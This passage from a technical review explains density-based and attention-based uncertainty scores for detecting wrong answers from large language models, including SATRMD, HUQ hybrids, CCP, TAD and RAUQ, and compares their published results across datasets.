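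One likely reason is that the test inputs came from the same datasets as the reference examples, so few of them were unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues had already shown that distance reveals little about quality in that situation. The reference examples are also a poor guide to what a large language model has learned, because they come from one benchmark and the model learned from a vast collection of other text.

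Small reference sets also cause a statistical problem. Mistral 7B's hidden representations have 4,096 dimensions, but 1,000 averaged texts can vary in at most 999 independent directions. Their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, so software has to use an approximation, and the distance can depend heavily on directions the reference set contains no information about.

### Distances for each token and layer

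Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, changed both the way of averaging and the choice of reference data. They measure a distance for every token at every layer and average the distances instead of the representations. For layer $l$ and an answer of $N$ tokens, the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD) is

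$$\mathrm{ATMD}_l(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)^{T}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)$$

where $h_l(t_i)$ is the representation of token $t_i$ at that layer. ATRMD is the relative version. It subtracts each token's distance to a background Gaussian, which Vazhentsev and colleagues fit on the tokens the model generates for prompts from a background dataset.

The order of averaging matters because deviations in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a representation has only one number, the centre is 0 and the variance is 1. If an answer has two tokens at 4 and −4, their average is 0, so the distance of the averaged representation is also 0. The distance of each token is 16, and so is ATMD. With $d^2$ as the squared distance for a fixed centre and covariance matrix, the general relationship is

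$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d^2(h_i,\mu) = d^2(\bar h,\mu) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d^2(h_i,\bar h)$$

The last term measures how widely the tokens spread around their own average, which the older method ignores. ATMD can still dilute a local error. If 49 tokens have a distance of 10 and a wrong year has a distance of 100, the average is only 11.8.

Using tokens also provides many more reference points. Two thousand answers of 100 tokens each give 200,000 representations, which is enough to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, although tokens from the same answer are not independent. The larger sample may account for some of the improvement, but the paper does not test its effect separately.

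As a second change, Vazhentsev and colleagues build the reference data from the model's own answers to a set of training prompts, keeping only the tokens from good answers. For datasets with short, multiple-choice or mathematical answers, a good answer has to match the reference answer exactly. For the others, it needs an AlignScore above 0.3, which is a fairly low threshold. They don't use the model's pre-training data, which are usually not public and would be too large anyway. They add that a model may perform poorly on parts of its own training data, so closeness to those data wouldn't guarantee a good answer.

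### Which layers worked

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Averaged representations again gave PRR values near or below zero on most of them, whichever layer they came from. These scores were useful only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and did not beat MSP even there. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat dialogues with summaries, where all the methods performed similarly.

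The middle layers usually gave the best token-level results, but the last layer was best on SamSum and the multiple-choice test MMLU with Gemma. With averaged representations, the last layer was usually best. The middle layers may contain more information about whether an answer is right, while the last layers prepare the choice of the next token. This explanation would fit earlier studies of hidden states, but comparing layers doesn't establish it.

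ATMD and ATRMD, which use tokens only from good answers, consistently outperformed versions that used tokens from all answers. The selection raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, which contains medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. If a model often answers such questions incorrectly, a reference set built from all its answers will contain many errors, so a new error will look familiar.

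The threshold for counting an answer as good made little difference on most datasets, but on MedQUAD, 0.3 was clearly better than the other values tested. A threshold of 0.1 lets wrong answers into the reference set, and 0.8 excludes some right ones.

### Learning how to combine the layers

Because the best layer varies between tasks, Vazhentsev and colleagues train a linear regression to combine the distances from all of them. This gives the supervised versions of the scores, SATMD and SATRMD. The procedure has six steps:

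1. The model answers the training prompts, and an automatic measure grades each answer.
2. The researchers split the graded answers into two parts. From the good answers in the first part, they compute a centre and a covariance matrix for each layer. SATRMD also needs a background centre and covariance matrix.
3. For every answer in the second part, good or bad, they compute ATMD or ATRMD at each layer.
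4. Principal component analysis reduces these distances to ten numbers.
5. The regression learns to predict the negative of an answer's grade from the ten numbers, so a higher prediction means a worse answer.
6. The researchers recompute the centres and covariance matrices from the whole training set and keep the regression for use on new answers.

The split keeps the regression from training on distances smaller than those it will receive in use. A covariance matrix fits the tokens used to estimate it better than it fits new ones, so distances computed on those same tokens are too small. Step 6 makes the final reference more precise, but it also changes the distances slightly after the regression has learned its weights.

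The reduction in step 4 is necessary because neighbouring layers give similar distances. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a regression on 32 correlated distances could assign large positive and negative weights that cancel out on the training data but not on new data. Ten or twenty components worked best on most datasets, and the results changed little with any number above five.

The final score is

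$$U(y) = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k\, z_k(y)$$

where $z_k$ are the ten components and the regression learns the weights $b_k$. The table compares SATMD and SATRMD with MSP for Llama 3.1 8B. The values are PRRs, with accuracy as the grade for GSM8k and MMLU and AlignScore for the others.

| Dataset | Task | MSP | SATMD | SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | News summaries | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
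| SamSum | Dialogue summaries | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News summaries | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical questions | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| MedQUAD | Medical questions | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| CoQA | Conversational questions | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
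| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

SATRMD beat MSP on six of the eleven datasets. Its advantage was large on the medical questions and mathematics, where answers are long and can vary in wording. MSP was much better on TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long and usually have one right version. The result on MMLU depended on the model. With Gemma, MSP reached 0.78 and SATRMD 0.54.

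MSP was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it doesn't learn from graded answers. For most datasets, SATMD and SATRMD used between 2,000 and 5,000 graded answers from the same source as the test questions. SAPLMA, an earlier detector that trains a small neural network directly on hidden representations, is a fairer comparison. With Llama, SATRMD had a higher PRR than SAPLMA on eight of the eleven datasets, although it uses only a linear regression. This suggests that the distances are useful features and that the graded answers don't explain the whole improvement over MSP.

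### What the learned score measures

MD began as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is, whereas ATMD measures how far an answer's tokens lie from those of the model's own good answers. A familiar input can still lead to a high ATMD. If a question is ambiguous, for example, the model's answer will often disagree with the reference answer. Few such answers will enter the set of good answers, so later answers to similar questions may lie far from that set. The distance then partly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, even though it uses the same formula as an epistemic score.

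The regression makes the score a less direct measure of distance from familiar data. It is fitted to all graded errors, whatever their cause, and does not have to associate greater distance with worse answers. If wrong answers in a dataset lie unusually close to the centre at one layer, the regression can lower the score as the distance at that layer grows.

SATMD and SATRMD are closer to estimates of total uncertainty than of epistemic uncertainty, because a regression that predicts the negative of a grade in effect estimates the expected loss, apart from a constant. But the estimate uses only the information in ten components, and it is affected by any mistakes the automatic grader makes.

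Learning from labels also undermines an advantage of density-based scores. The original MD could detect inputs unlike the training data without needing labeled errors. A regression has no examples of such inputs to learn from, and its weights may not suit a new task. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that supervised scores did significantly worse on datasets left out of training, and they advise caution when using the method on tasks without graded answers to train on.

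## The hybrid score applied to large language models

MSP did better on trivia, and SATRMD did better on medical questions and mathematics, so Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried two ways of combining them in the same 2025 paper. HUQ-SATRMD combines the two scores using the rank rule from 2023. SATRMD+MSP adds the answer's probability as a feature in SATRMD's regression.

### A rank rule and a learned weight

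HUQ-SATRMD keeps the three branches of HUQ, using MSP as the aleatoric score and replacing the density-based score with SATRMD. It ranks both scores against the subset of graded training answers used to fit the regression weights. Outside the in-distribution group, it takes a weighted average of the two ranks, as in HUQ, with weight $\alpha$ on MSP.

The branches have a somewhat different meaning here than they did for classifiers. SATRMD predicts an answer's grade, so the "in-distribution" group contains the answers with good predicted grades, whether or not they are familiar. HUQ ranks the answers in that group by MSP alone.

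SATRMD+MSP adds a term $b_P\, P(y \mid x)$ to SATRMD's regression formula, without using branches or ranks. The regression learns the weight $b_P$ together with the other weights.

HUQ is less flexible than the regression because its weight $\alpha$ cannot be negative. If two answers have the same SATRMD score, the less probable one never gets the lower HUQ score. HUQ can ignore MSP, but only the regression can reverse it, which made a large difference for Gemma 2 9B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. With ROUGE-L as the grade, MSP had a PRR of −0.53 and SATMD, the version without a background distance, had −0.02. The regression turned these inputs into a score with a PRR of 0.58, while HUQ stayed at −0.53.

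Length probably explains the result. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, reached 0.56 on the same answers. Every extra token lowers the probability, so if longer answers overlap more with the reference text, MSP will reject many of the better ones first. A regression can learn to associate high probability with worse answers, but the same weight would make the uncertainty estimates worse on a trivia dataset, where high-probability answers are usually correct.

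The scale of the probabilities also affects the two methods differently. Long answers all have probabilities close to zero, so the probability barely varies between them as a regression input, but their ranks still differ. With Llama, adding the probability changed SATRMD's PRR by about 0.02 or less on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail, PubMedQA and MedQUAD, where outputs are long. It raised the PRR by 0.31 on TriviaQA and MMLU, where outputs are short.

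Ranks can also adjust to a new task if the reference set contains similar answers. Suppose the set has 60 long answers with probabilities near zero and 40 short ones with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the MSP of a new short answer rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the answer moves up eight places. If all 100 reference answers were long, nearly every short answer would get the lowest rank, so MSP would not help distinguish them.

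### Results on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested both hybrids with Llama and Gemma on the eleven datasets they had used for SATRMD. They graded outputs on the three summarisation sets, as well as PubMedQA and MedQUAD, with both ROUGE-L and AlignScore, and outputs on the other six sets with either AlignScore or accuracy, which gave 16 PRR values per model. They compared the hybrids with twelve existing scores, most of which measure agreement among five sampled answers to the same prompt.

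The table shows some of the results for Llama. The last column gives the best of the eleven existing scores other than MSP.

| Dataset | Grade | MSP | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | ROUGE-L | −0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| SamSum | ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| SamSum | AlignScore | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
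| CNN/Daily Mail | AlignScore | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| MedQUAD | AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| SciQ | AlignScore | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The rank rule worked most clearly on SciQ, where MSP and SATRMD were about equally good and HUQ did better than both, as one would expect if MSP and SATRMD catch different errors. On MMLU, the learned weight was far better than the rank rule, but not with Gemma, where MSP alone reached 0.78, SATRMD+MSP 0.77 and HUQ-SATRMD 0.76.

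On TriviaQA with Llama, DegMat and SAR, two scores based on sampled answers, both reached 0.71, slightly ahead of both hybrids. With Gemma, SATRMD+MSP reached 0.79, slightly ahead of DegMat and of SAR, which reached 0.78. HUQ-SATRMD did worse than MSP on this dataset with both models.

The paper summarises its results by ranking the methods on each of the 16 measures and averaging each method's ranks, so a lower mean rank is better.

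| Score | Mean rank, Llama | Mean rank, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SATRMD+MSP | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| SAPLMA | 5.50 | 5.19 |
| SAR | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Perplexity | 7.38 | 6.81 |
| MSP | 7.81 | 8.81 |

The two hybrids lead by a wide margin, but the average counts a dataset twice if it has two grades. Summaries and medical questions supply 10 of the 16 measures, and MSP did worst on these tasks. Also, among the existing scores, only SAPLMA and Factoscope, a deep network that uses several internal signals, learned from graded answers as the hybrids did.

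Across both models, SATRMD+MSP improved on both of its own inputs on 17 of the 32 measures, and HUQ-SATRMD did so on 12. HUQ-SATRMD often only matched its better input. On CoQA with Llama, for instance, it and MSP both had a PRR of 0.450. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

The metric used to grade summaries can change which hybrid looks better. For the same SamSum summaries, HUQ-SATRMD leads by 0.10 under ROUGE-L, while SATRMD+MSP leads by 0.11 under AlignScore. The AlignScore result is more relevant to an operator who cares about factual support, since word overlap is a weak indicator of whether a summary is true.

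### MSP's failure on XSum

On XSum, rejecting summaries by MSP was worse than rejecting them at random. Its PRR was −0.34 with Llama and −0.35 with Gemma under ROUGE-L, and −0.13 and −0.14 under AlignScore. Length alone can't explain this, because perplexity, which is normalized for length, did just as badly. One possible reason is that XSum's reference summaries are heavily reworded. A model that copies a sentence from the article may be very confident in each word, but the sentence will share few words with the reference.

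The failure may depend on the grading and the model. In *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025), perplexity detected hallucinations on XSum with a ROC-AUC of 0.81 for Mistral 7B, but only 0.54 on CoQA. The paper's own detector, which measures distances between probability distributions, did best on XSum, at 0.93. These scores measure how well each method detects hallucinations, not how well it ranks summaries by overlap with a reference, so low probability may indicate unsupported content on XSum even when it doesn't indicate low overlap.

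HUQ-SATRMD avoided MSP's failure by relying almost entirely on SATRMD. Its PRR was 0.395, compared with 0.389 for SATRMD alone. But applying the same rule to SATMD lowered the PRR from 0.19 to −0.33. The search could have reproduced SATMD's ranking by setting $\alpha$ to 0 and leaving the in-distribution group empty, but HUQ-SATMD ended up close to MSP instead.

The same thing happened with Gemma on PubMedQA and MedQUAD. On MedQUAD under ROUGE-L, for example, HUQ-SATMD had a PRR of −0.388 and MSP −0.389. A shift in SATMD's values between tuning and use could cause this, because the final recomputation of the centres and covariance matrices changes the distances. If most new answers then fall below the threshold for the in-distribution group, HUQ ranks them by MSP alone. The paper doesn't discuss this, but users can check for it by comparing how many answers fall into each group during tuning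 and in use.

With learned weights, adding a good feature can also make a regression worse at ranking, even on the kind of data it was trained on. On SciQ with Llama, SATMD+MSP had a PRR of 0.18, while its inputs had 0.39 and 0.58. On MMLU with Gemma, it had 0.32, compared with 0.66 for SATMD and 0.78 for MSP. One reason may be that the regression minimises the error of its predicted grades, while PRR depends only on their order.

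### Testing on datasets left out of training

To test how well the combinations transfer, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained them on all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one. They used 400 examples from each training dataset and AlignScore as the target throughout. They report results for Llama on five of the eleven datasets. The table compares these results with those from training the same methods on the test dataset's own training examples.

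| Dataset and grade | MSP | HUQ-SATRMD, same dataset | HUQ-SATRMD, left out | SATRMD+MSP, same dataset | SATRMD+MSP, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
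| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

HUQ-SATRMD had the best mean rank of the eight methods in this test, 1.71, followed by MSP with 2.29 and SATRMD+MSP with 3.00. SAPLMA and Factoscope tied for last with 7.00. Each hybrid beat MSP on four of the seven measures, but where SATRMD+MSP did worse than MSP, it trailed by much more than HUQ-SATRMD did, especially on TruthfulQA and on SamSum under ROUGE-L.

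On five of the seven measures, HUQ-SATRMD was within 0.04 of MSP. It seems to have transferred well mainly by relying on MSP when SATRMD helped little. This was safe on the five datasets in the table because MSP had a positive PRR on all of them. The table omits XSum and PubMedQA, where MSP was worse than random or close to it. A hybrid that relies on MSP could do badly there, so the test doesn't show that HUQ-SATRMD transfers safely to every kind of task.

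HUQ-SATRMD did better on MMLU after training on other datasets than after training on MMLU itself. The paper takes the method's strong result on MMLU as a sign of broad generalisation, but the difference may also mean that the search on MMLU's own data produced poor settings.

Other work on trained detectors is less encouraging. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector it considered was no better than random on data from a different source. On familiar data, simple linear probes often outperformed more elaborate methods. It recommends that future detectors target narrower kinds of hallucination and mark the passages that are wrong.

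In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) got much better results with learned combinations. They trained classifiers on many uncertainty scores for two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The best of four classifiers had a higher ROC-AUC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. When they trained the classifiers on a related dataset instead, the best one still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, and the change of dataset never lowered its ROC-AUC by more than 0.03.

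This transfer was less demanding than the test on left-out datasets because each classifier was transferred only between two datasets of the same type, such as two sets of mathematics problems. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions. Their inputs may also transfer more easily than a distance at layer 14 of a network, whose meaning can change from one dataset to another. Most of their inputs run from 0 to 1, and many measure agreement among sampled answers, which means much the same thing on any dataset.

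The results also suggest that a hybrid needs different kinds of input. When the classifiers used only token probabilities from a single answer, they beat the best single score in just 11 of 20 cases. The study could not include SATRMD because it requires hidden states, which the companies that run these models do not make available to users.

### Scoring single claims

A single score for a whole answer is of limited use when two of the thirty statements in a biography are false. The 2025 paper therefore also tested the hybrids on individual claims. For this task it replaced MSP with claim-conditioned probability (CCP). *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) developed CCP to ignore uncertainty unrelated to whether a claim is true.

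When a model writes "Her father was a", it may be unsure about three different things. It may hesitate over which fact to give next, over how to word it, or over the fact itself. Only the last of these suggests a possible error. CCP separates them with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each word $x_j$ it swaps in the most probable alternatives $x_j^k$ and computes

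$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\text{probability of the alternatives that entail the original}}{\text{probability of the alternatives that entail or contradict it}}$$

The original word counts as entailing itself. Suppose the model writes "doctor" with a probability of 0.40, and the alternatives are "physician" (0.20), "lawyer" (0.15) and "keen" (0.25), as in "a keen gardener". "Physician" has the same meaning as "doctor", "lawyer" contradicts it, and "keen" starts a different claim, so CCP leaves "keen" out. The CCP of "doctor" is (0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.80, twice the probability the model gave the word. The uncertainty score of a claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "the" given a CCP of 1.

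Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by seven language models in four languages. An automatic fact-checker that consults external sources provided the labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Mistral 7B. PR-AUC in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is higher when a larger share of the flagged claims are false.

| Score | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
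|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Probability of the claim | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD+CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ-SATRMD, with CCP | 0.750 | 0.410 |

Random scores have a PR-AUC equal to the share of false claims. SAPLMA was close to random, so about one claim in six was probably false. Both hybrids improved on CCP, but by less than CCP improved on the plain probability, so for this task, removing irrelevant variation from the probability mattered more than adding a second signal.

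### Computing time and graded answers

The main practical advantage over sampling is speed. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the average time per batch with Llama, including the time to generate the answers.

| Score | Seconds per batch | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.10 | none |
| SAPLMA | 2.10 | 0.04% |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 2.21 | 5.3% |
| SATRMD+MSP | 2.26 | 7.6% |
| Lexical similarity | 8.69 | 315% |
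| Semantic entropy | 9.47 | 350% |
| SAR | 16.89 | 700% |

The last three scores use five sampled answers, so they would take less time to compute with fewer samples. The difference in time between the two hybrids is probably not meaningful, since both compute the same distances and the times varied by more than a second between batches.

These times don't include the preparation. For each kind of task, someone has to collect prompts, run the model on them and grade the answers using reference texts, human annotators or a stronger model. On most datasets except SamSum and MedQUAD, 200 to 500 graded answers gave results only slightly worse than the full 2,000 to 5,000. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, fewer than 200 were enough to beat MSP by a wide margin. This work is manageable for a hospital or a library with a steady stream of similar questions, but for a general chatbot it is hard to say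 which prompts the sample should contain.

An operator who switches models has to fit the hybrid score again, because hidden states and mistakes differ between models.

### Later models

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran all these tests on models with seven to nine billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and lacked the computing power to test a 70-billion-parameter model. Current systems are far more capable. Larger models make fewer mistakes on these datasets, which leaves fewer bad answers to learn from, and their remaining mistakes may look different inside the network.

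A later study by several of the same researchers suggests that SATRMD's performance depends on how a model generates text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested SATRMD on models that start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at once over several rounds. The table shows the mean PRR across eight datasets for two of these models, counting only rejection rates up to 50%. TAD is the trained method from *Unconditional Truthfulness*.

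| Score | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| SATRMD | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| SAPLMA | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| TAD | 0.37 | 0.38 |

SAPLMA, which learns directly from the hidden representations, did better than SATRMD on both models, although SATRMD had beaten it on most datasets with Llama. The study attributes SATRMD's weak results to its features, which were designed for models that write one token at a time. The study did not test the combinations with MSP, but MSP was so weak on these models that it would probably have added little.

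In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, including distance-based ones, on three older open models. The four tasks covered text unsupported by a supplied document, wrong short answers, poorly supported long answers, and failures to reject questions about things that do not exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed with the task and the model. A hybrid that did well on science questions answered by Llama may therefore be a poor choice for checking summaries from another model.

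## Combining token probabilities with attention and other internal signals

The hybrids tested so far use the model's token probabilities without adjusting them, but the model calculates each one as if everything it has already written were correct. After an early mistake, it can therefore assign high probabilities to later words that are false.

Suppose a botanist was born in Ghent, Belgium, but a model writes "She was born in Lyon, France". The model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.20 and, once "Lyon" is in the text, gives "France" 0.98. The city and the country are both wrong, but only the city has a low probability, so a system that scores each claim separately would flag Lyon and accept France.

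The score for France should take the doubt about Lyon into account. If $T_i$ means that word $i$ is right and $F_i$ that it is wrong, the law of total probability gives

$$P(T_i) = P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})\,P(T_{i-1}) + P(T_i \mid F_{i-1})\,\big(1 - P(T_{i-1})\big)$$

We can treat the model's probabilities as chances of being right and assume that, if she wasn't born in Lyon, there is a 10% chance she was born elsewhere in France. The probability for France is then 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or about 0.28. The model outputs the 0.98 but not the 0.10, so a method has to estimate the 0.10 another way.

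Among scores for whole answers, this problem affects perplexity more than MSP, which stays low because it is a product that includes 0.20. "Lyon" alone has a perplexity of 5, but if the model adds nine tokens about the city with a probability of 0.98 each, perplexity falls to 1.2.

In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the world's most widely spoken language that is not an official language of the United States. It began its answer with "Spanish" and then repeated the wording of the question. Every token after the first had a high probability, so an uncertainty score based on token probabilities was only 0.06. The answer's similarity to the reference was 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

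### Learning how doubt passes between tokens

Trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), a method by Vazhentsev and colleagues, uses attention weights to estimate how much each token depends on earlier ones. For every new token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 weights between a token and the one before it. TAD learns from examples how these weights relate to errors.

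Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *Unconditional Truthfulness*, stayed close to the equation above. They found that Gemma 7B gave the largest weight to the immediately preceding token in 76% of cases, so they considered only that token. A regression learned to predict the missing term, with the training target

$$P(T_i \mid F_{i-1}) = \frac{\hat p_i - P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})\,\hat p_{i-1}}{1-\hat p_{i-1}}$$

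where $\hat p_i$ is an estimate, based on the reference answer, of whether token $i$ is right. This target can take impossible values. If the two estimates are 0.90 for the current token and 0.99 for the previous one, and the model's probability is 0.98, the "probability" comes out at −7.

The 2025 version drops the formula and predicts each token's confidence directly:

$$C(y_i) = C\big(\mathrm{Att}_i,\; P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x),\; C_{<i}\big)$$

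$\mathrm{Att}_i$ contains the attention weights on several preceding tokens, and $C_{<i}$ contains the confidence values already computed for them. The regression also receives the probabilities of those tokens. Training has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of prompts, and an automatic measure grades each answer against a reference. Every token in the answer gets this grade as its target.
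2. A first regression learns to predict the grade from token probabilities alone.
3. A second regression learns from the probabilities, the attention weights and the first regression's predictions for earlier tokens.

The first regression is necessary because all tokens in an answer have the same target. If the second regression received the true grades of earlier tokens as input during training, it could copy them, which would be useless for new answers. In use, TAD starts with the probability of the first token, computes the confidence of each later token in turn and subtracts the average from 1. For the answer about Spanish, this gave an uncertainty of 0.75.

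Because every token in an answer has the same target, TAD also doesn't learn which token is wrong. If a biography with one false date gets a grade of 0.9, the target is 0.9 for the false date and for all the correct words. The token values are therefore closer to predictions of the answer's grade than to estimates of the chance that a particular word is right.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested TAD with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on eleven datasets for summarisation, translation and question answering, including mathematics. The table compares TAD with some of the 21 other scores they tested. PRR here covers only rejection rates up to 50%, and lower mean ranks are better.

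| Score | Mean PRR, Llama | Mean rank, Llama | Mean rank, Gemma | Mean rank, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.545 | 1.82 | 2.36 | 1.27 |
| Sheeps | 0.510 | 3.09 | 8.09 | 4.73 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.499 | 4.45 | 4.64 | 3.55 |
| SATRMD | 0.481 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 5.55 |
| MSP | 0.336 | 10.55 | 10.27 | 12.91 |

The first four scores are trained on graded answers. Sheeps is a detector that uses hidden states, and Lookback Lens compares a model's attention to the prompt with its attention to its own output. SATRMD is the regression on token distances. The SATRMD row probably refers to the hybrid with MSP, because a later paper by many of the same researchers reports identical results under the name SATRMD+MSP.

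TAD beat Sheeps and Lookback Lens in 82% of the 33 combinations of model and dataset. Its clearest failure was on SciQ's science questions, where it reached a PRR of 0.49 with Llama, compared with 0.58 for SATRMD. The paper describes TAD as trailing only Lookback Lens there, and only marginally, but its table shows four trained methods with higher scores.

Attention contributed most of the improvement, and adding probabilities brought a small but consistent gain. A version that predicted the grade of the whole answer directly, without passing confidence from token to token, had a mean PRR 0.027 lower. Passing confidence between tokens helps, but a good part of TAD's advantage over MSP comes from learning which attention patterns accompany bad answers. The regression is linear and adds about 5% to the running time.

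TAD's advantage over MSP nearly disappears on new data. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on all but one of the question-answering datasets and tested it on the one left out. Its mean PRR over five such tests was 0.434, compared with 0.419 for MSP, and MSP did better on mathematics and multiple choice. When they tested on summarization and translation instead of question answering, all the trained methods did much worse than MSP.

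### Attention heads that react to errors

*Recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification* (RAUQ) uses a fixed formula instead of a trained regression. Vazhentsev and others introduced it in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* after noticing a pattern in a few attention heads. When they asked Llama what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII, it answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a fairly high weight throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

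RAUQ looks for such heads without using any labels. In each layer $l$ it picks the head that gives the preceding token the highest average weight over the answer:

$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$$

Here $a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$ is the weight of head $h$ from token $i$ to the token before it. The confidence of the first token is its probability. For each later token, RAUQ mixes the token's own probability with the confidence of the previous token, scaled by the attention weight:

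$$c_l(y_i) = \alpha\,P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) + (1-\alpha)\,a^{l,h_l}_{i,i-1}\,c_l(y_{i-1})$$

The table applies the formula to "Born in Lyon, France", with each word as one token and $\alpha$ set to 0.2. The attention weights are invented and drop at "Lyon", the false city.

| Token | Probability | Attention to previous token | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born | 0.90 | n/a | 0.90 | 0.90 |
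| in | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.77 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.70 × 0.22 | 0.32 |

The confidence for "France" is 0.32 instead of 0.98 because RAUQ carries over the low confidence for "Lyon". To score the answer, RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of the confidences, which gives 0.75 for this layer. If the attention at "Lyon" had stayed at 0.80, the score would have been 0.43. The logarithm of perplexity is 0.45 in both cases because it doesn't depend on attention. RAUQ repeats the calculation for each layer in the middle third of the network and keeps the highest score.

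The effect of doubt about one token fades quickly under this formula. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.7, each step passes on 56% of any change in confidence, so only about 6% remains after five tokens. Doubt about Lyon still affects France, which comes right after it, but a false birthplace in the first sentence of a biography would have almost no direct effect on the confidence of a related claim three sentences later.

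The researchers tested RAUQ on nine models and twelve datasets. The table shows the mean PRR for four base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions. Perplexity is the most informative comparison because RAUQ with $\alpha = 1$ ranks answers in the same order.

| Task | MSP | Perplexity | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
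| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Translation | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

RAUQ averaged 0.384 across the three tasks, compared with 0.357 for perplexity, the strongest of the other scores. It beat perplexity on question answering and translation but not on summarization, and it adds only 0.3% to the running time.

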